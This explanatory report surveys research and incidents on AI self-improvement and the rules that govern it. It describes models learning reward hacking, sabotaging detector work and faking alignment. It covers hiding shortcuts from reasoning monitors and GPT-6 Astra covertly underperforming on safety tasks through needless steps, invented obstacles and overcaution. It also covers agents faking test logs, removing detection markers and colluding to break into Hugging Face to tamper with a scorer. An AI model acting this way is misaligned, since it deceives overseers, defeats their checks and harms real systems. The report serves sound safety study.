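In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking. The researchers taught a pretrained model about reward hacks, either through specially written documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these hacks.

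Anthropic's researchers expected the model to learn reward hacking, and it did. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their account of what they hadn't expected. At the point where the model learned to hack, it also began to do things it hadn't been trained to do: reason about malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage safety work. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

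After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anthropic found three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Anthropic attributes this to the model no longer associating the hack with bad behaviour in general.

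The study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers had taught the model about the hacks beforehand. A later experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), came closer to ordinary training. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that were open to hacking. An environment is a set of tasks with the software that runs and scores them. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests to get the answers, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model never carried out such attacks before this training.

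The two experiments differ on how far the misbehaviour spreads. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it had no visible grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* says the model refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but could be induced to help when the prompt made the request a graded task. Ordinary safety tests may therefore miss the problem. Even if the misbehaviour is confined to graded tasks, that would offer little protection in a self-improvement loop, where almost every task has a grader.

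### Repairing the training environments

Anthropic has had to repair faulty environments in its real training too. In February 2026, during training, Claude Mythos Preview began writing comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had none. It had also learned to add many warnings and qualifications, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave it higher scores for them. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environment, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026).

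By the spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt much of the review process. More than 10% of the environments had some fault. In some cases a person had dismissed a valid warning from the review software as a false alarm.

Anthropic's production models didn't attack anything in the simulations where Hacker-Opus did. This supports the case for finding and repairing bad environments, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differed in other parts of their training. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter, and recommend combining better environments with monitoring and inoculation prompting.

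### Why penalising written reasoning can backfire

A model's written reasoning often reveals that it is taking a shortcut. Penalising the model whenever this happens can lead it to give up the shortcut, or to keep taking it without saying so.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied this kind of penalty. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

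Google avoids training directly against its monitors, the programs that look for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. Instead, it uses their warnings to find and repair weak environments. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes this policy from Google's safety report and notes that it is limited because Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a reasoning monitor when it has a motive to. The model's reasoning is readable by default, however, and it does worse on hard tasks when it evades the monitor.

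Developers can also reward openness before they start reinforcement learning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", had influenced its answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following wrong hints.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Undetected hacks after it |
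|---|---|
| Acknowledging hints | 6% |
| None | 88% |
| Resisting hints | 99% |

The model mentioned the hints' influence 8% of the time at first, 42% after the extra training and 94% after reinforcement learning. This makes reward hacking easier to detect but doesn't stop it. The experiment also used planted hints, which are much simpler than the exploits an agent can find over hundreds of steps. The results still suggest that honest reasoning is more useful to developers than reasoning that only looks clean.

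### Covert underperformance in safety research

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra did strangely poor work on safety projects. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

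OpenAI tested for the problem using pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The names, comments and documentation presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and 16% for the capabilities tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored essentially the same on both.

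The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, reports how the gap changed as OpenAI excluded more and more runs.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs where the model expressed some ethical doubt but never said it had decided to hold back. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that Astra is overcautious about tasks that resemble misuse. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to slow safety research or hide its abilities. The exclusions don't prove that ethical doubt caused the poor work, because the model may express more doubt on tasks it would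 do badly for other reasons.

Training may have rewarded this behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders scored silent withholding higher than an open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was responsible. Removing the effect of one training dataset from the finished model's weights eliminated the gap, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain it.

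The motive matters less if agents do much of the safety research. A safety team that gets covertly poor work may conclude that a good method doesn't work, or that a dangerous model is harmless. If the ratio in OpenAI's test held for real projects, Astra would get 1.6 times as much done on capabilities as on safety. Real use gives much weaker evidence of a gap. In requests from OpenAI's own staff, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates are probably minimums, since most cases of withholding in the experiment contained no such statement.

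Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. The OpenAI employee known as roon says the model seems uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to evade safeguards, and doubts that it has a malicious aim. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both can be right, but Nanda's point matters more to anyone who relies on the results.

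### Can training remove covert behaviour?

Some laboratory results are encouraging. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, and OpenAI trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious cases remained. The models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which probably explains part of the improvement.

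A separate group deliberately trained models to underperform, then tried to recover their abilities using weaker evaluators. Training the models to imitate good work and then applying reinforcement learning restored 88–99% of the lost performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the models gamed the reward. Nobody has shown that this method would work on Astra, whose underperformance was accidental and depends on how a task is described.

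Incomplete reporting persists in newer models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports.

### Agents that can change their own checks

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how a self-improving system can defeat a check. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and even wrote fake logs that showed the tests passing. When the researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, they scored each agent with a program that checked for special markers in the record of its tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so the program could no longer detect a false claim. The researchers discovered this by examining the system's record of the agent's changes.

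The experiment took place in a controlled setting and did no harm, but the same could happen in any system that can edit the code its evaluator depends on. The most direct protection is to keep the evaluator and the logs it reads where the agent can't change them. Recuris does part of this by keeping its acceptance test fixed.

An agent can also become less safe without altering its tests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow as they gain experience, and found that all four kinds of change led to safety problems. In one example, a customer-service agent learned from its memory that refunds led to high ratings, so it began offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for. In another, a coding agent went from refusing over 99% of harmful requests to refusing about 54% after it built up a memory of past work, probably because a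 record of successful tasks gives an agent many examples of completing requests and few of refusing them.

Instructions that warned agents about these risks helped, but far from completely. A stronger remedy is to test each new version on held-out tasks, like those that exposed the Mendel Gödel Machine's inflated gains. But a test of coding skill can't detect a loss of safety, and users' votes in RSI Arena didn't detect one either. Developers therefore also need held-out safety tests, repeated after every round of changes.

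### Incidents outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt writes that the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

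The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. They still cheated, but this belief led them to put great effort into making it look legitimate. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the scorer. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigation covered only one week of the agents' behaviour, using data OpenAI supplied. The investigators didn't assess the company's safeguards or how far the agents had got into its systems. They also didn't establish that earlier training had caused the behaviour. However, Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The experiments with Hacker-Opus make reward hacking in training a plausible cause, but they were simulations with a different company's model.

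In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Xataka attributes them to faulty configurations. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* adds a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts, and it later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. No one can calculate an incident rate from these counts, because companies differ in how much their agents do and how closely anyone monitors them.

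After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that it used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. OpenAI also changed what it monitors. A long-running agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so OpenAI's *Safety alignment long horizon models* argues for judging the whole trajectory. In one example, an agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to recover them from the private part of the evaluation.

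OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and a chance to go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the test. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so good behaviour on the same kind of test would now be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

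## What rules and checks apply to AI that improves AI?

Most limits on using AI to improve AI are self-imposed by developers. In their published safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each promise extra precautions when AI reaches set levels of ability, including in automated AI research. Politicians have proposed binding limits, but none has become law.

### Where the companies draw the line

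OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one, which a model can reach in either of two ways.

| Level | What a model must do to reach it | What the company then promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | No release until it has sufficiently reduced the risks |
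| OpenAI, Critical | Outdo human research scientists, or deliver a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development, even with no plan to release |
| Google, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 and a safety case |
| Google, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |
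| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Full logs of AI development, security research, alignment tests and outside review |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires one before releasing such a model or putting it to high-risk use inside the company, but not before developing it further. Google's security levels describe how well it protects a model's weights from theft and tampering.

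In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research.

The companies' tests set different thresholds. Progress at three times the old pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one, although the two also use different baselines. Google's test uses the word "substantially" without putting a number on it.

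In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its test in a way that excludes an important case. Suppose research would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the overall pace had not risen. AI could therefore do much of a company's research without reaching the threshold, as long as it couldn't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic acknowledges that it has been hard to find a measurable test for the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement".

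### How OpenAI and Anthropic rated their models

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated Astra High for self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released at that level, and rated Sol below High. Mowshowitz, quoting OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), lists five tests behind the rating. In one, the models had to work out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, and in another they had to write faster programs for an OpenAI chip. The other three involved training: cutting the time needed to train a small language model, improving an existing model within a fixed budget, and building models for machine-learning competitions. Mowshowitz thinks these tests are good enough only when combined with what OpenAI's staff learn from using the models.

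OpenAI says a model at this level could corrupt research by altering test results, producing bad training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. If the damage got past human review, it could weaken the safety of later models. OpenAI also says a research agent might obtain login credentials or model weights and run without authorisation.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. It argues that independent bodies should make these decisions, and that OpenAI has never defined what safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgment with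 little outside accountability.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from automated research by Claude Mythos 5.1 to be low, because the model remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers. This is consistent with OpenAI's High rating, since a model reaches that level by being as useful as a good assistant, a much lower bar than replacing the research staff.

Anthropic also limits what some customers can do with its models. It says a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 switches to an Opus model when it detects work on developing leading language models.

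### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February no longer commits it to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

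Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards or delay until it can. Neither promise covers a close race in which one company has weak safeguards,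 which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so.

Critics see this as a retreat. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a statement accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the dropped commitment.

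OpenAI's recent conduct suggests that a company can withstand some delay. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company began slowing development after the Hugging Face break-in in July and early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. But these were short delays by a leading company, and they don't show that it could stop for a year while its rivals continued.

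### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its policy requires outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that matters to the conclusion. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

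In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

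An argument that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and AI that speeds up research would weaken it sooner. METR's agreement covers misalignment but not Anthropic's separate judgment about automated research. The two risks are connected, though, because a misaligned model that helps train and test its successors could sabotage them. Anthropic's policy describes this work as the most likely setting for such sabotage in the near term.

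### Proposals for binding rules

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

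In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, only on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Casar uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that builds better AI. The proposed ban has no legal force so far. Democrats will control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature, as Transformer notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

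On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan for Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact doesn't yet exist, and the proposed topics don't include a ban on self-improvement. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

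Laws already in force mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as they do for automated AI research. In Illinois, a law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The disclosures and audits can show whether a company keeps to its own thresholds, but California's law lets the company choose them.

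### Would ordinary reinforcement learning count?

Reinforcement learning on tool results, such as the training that taught a small model to design rockets, does not by itself trigger any of the company thresholds, which depend on what a model can do or how fast AI progresses, whatever the training method. The Sanders and Casar bill also bans systems by their traits, so the same training could be legal for a rocket model but illegal if it produced a model with a listed trait. The bill's pause on advanced development would presumably stop such training for leading models anyway.

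A ban on "AI that builds better AI" is harder to apply because the phrase could have at least three meanings. The table applies each one to systems described earlier.

| System | AI's output helps produce a better AI | AI chooses what to change in an AI system | The improved AI makes the next changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent agent | No | No | No |
| Rocket model | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve speeding up Gemini's training | Yes | Partly | No |
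| Agents in RSI Arena | Yes | Yes | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A law banning AI that improves AI, in the broadest sense, would make ordinary reinforcement learning illegal, because the model learns from its own attempts. An engineer who had a coding agent fix a bug in training software would also break the law. The ban would cover much of Anthropic's daily work, since Claude writes most of the company's code.

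If a law bans only loops in which AI chooses the changes, the rocket training is legal, because people wrote the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A law that banned "self-improving loops" without that condition might unintentionally ban the rocket training too, because the updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

The narrowest meaning covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, which spent two weeks rewriting a simple coding agent, but could miss a company where AI did nearly all the research and a person approved each new model. A rule against improvement "without human direction" would have the same gap unless it specified how much direction is enough. The second meaning, combined with a minimum amount of computing power, seems the most workable because it would cover large-scale automated research but exempt student projects and engineering tools.

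### The argument over a pause

The case for a pause starts from the possibility that progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to check it. If safety currently depends on what models can't do, developers need time to find protections that will still work when models can do more. Anthropic's policy adds that, past its threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessments. A deceptive model could then tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Independent checks would be easier to establish before that point than after.

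A law could also remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the commitment, at least within one country, because a company that stopped would not lose ground to domestic rivals. Some in the industry seem open to this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions a joint call by AI executives for a slowdown in AI research. Anthropic's policy says that outside bodies governing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its safety recommendations.

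Opponents can reply that a national ban only moves the race abroad. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the least cautious developer might still determine how fast AI advances. Google similarly says that the benefits of its own framework to society depend on other developers adopting similar protections. This objection supports an international agreement more than it counts against any pause, but such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

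Large training runs would be the easiest to detect because they need data centres full of chips. An agent that rewrites its own harness would be much harder to detect, since its weights never change, and so would experiments like AutoResearch's, which use a single chip. To detect these, inspectors would have to see what happens inside companies. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, which would create the kind of record inspectors would need. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that outside access is possible. But those companies volunteered, and a government that regards AI as a military asset may not let foreign inspectors in.

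An effective ban would also have drawbacks. Agents already do some safety research, including Anthropic's experiment on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and a broad ban could stop that too. There is still little evidence that self-improvement compounds, so a country might give up useful research to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway.

Waiting for proof is also risky, because a threshold based on the measured pace of progress may trigger only after progress has begun to accelerate, which could leave little time to respond. Governments could instead agree on the threshold and the inspections now, and pause AI development only if AI reaches the threshold. They would first have to agree on a common measure, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not done.
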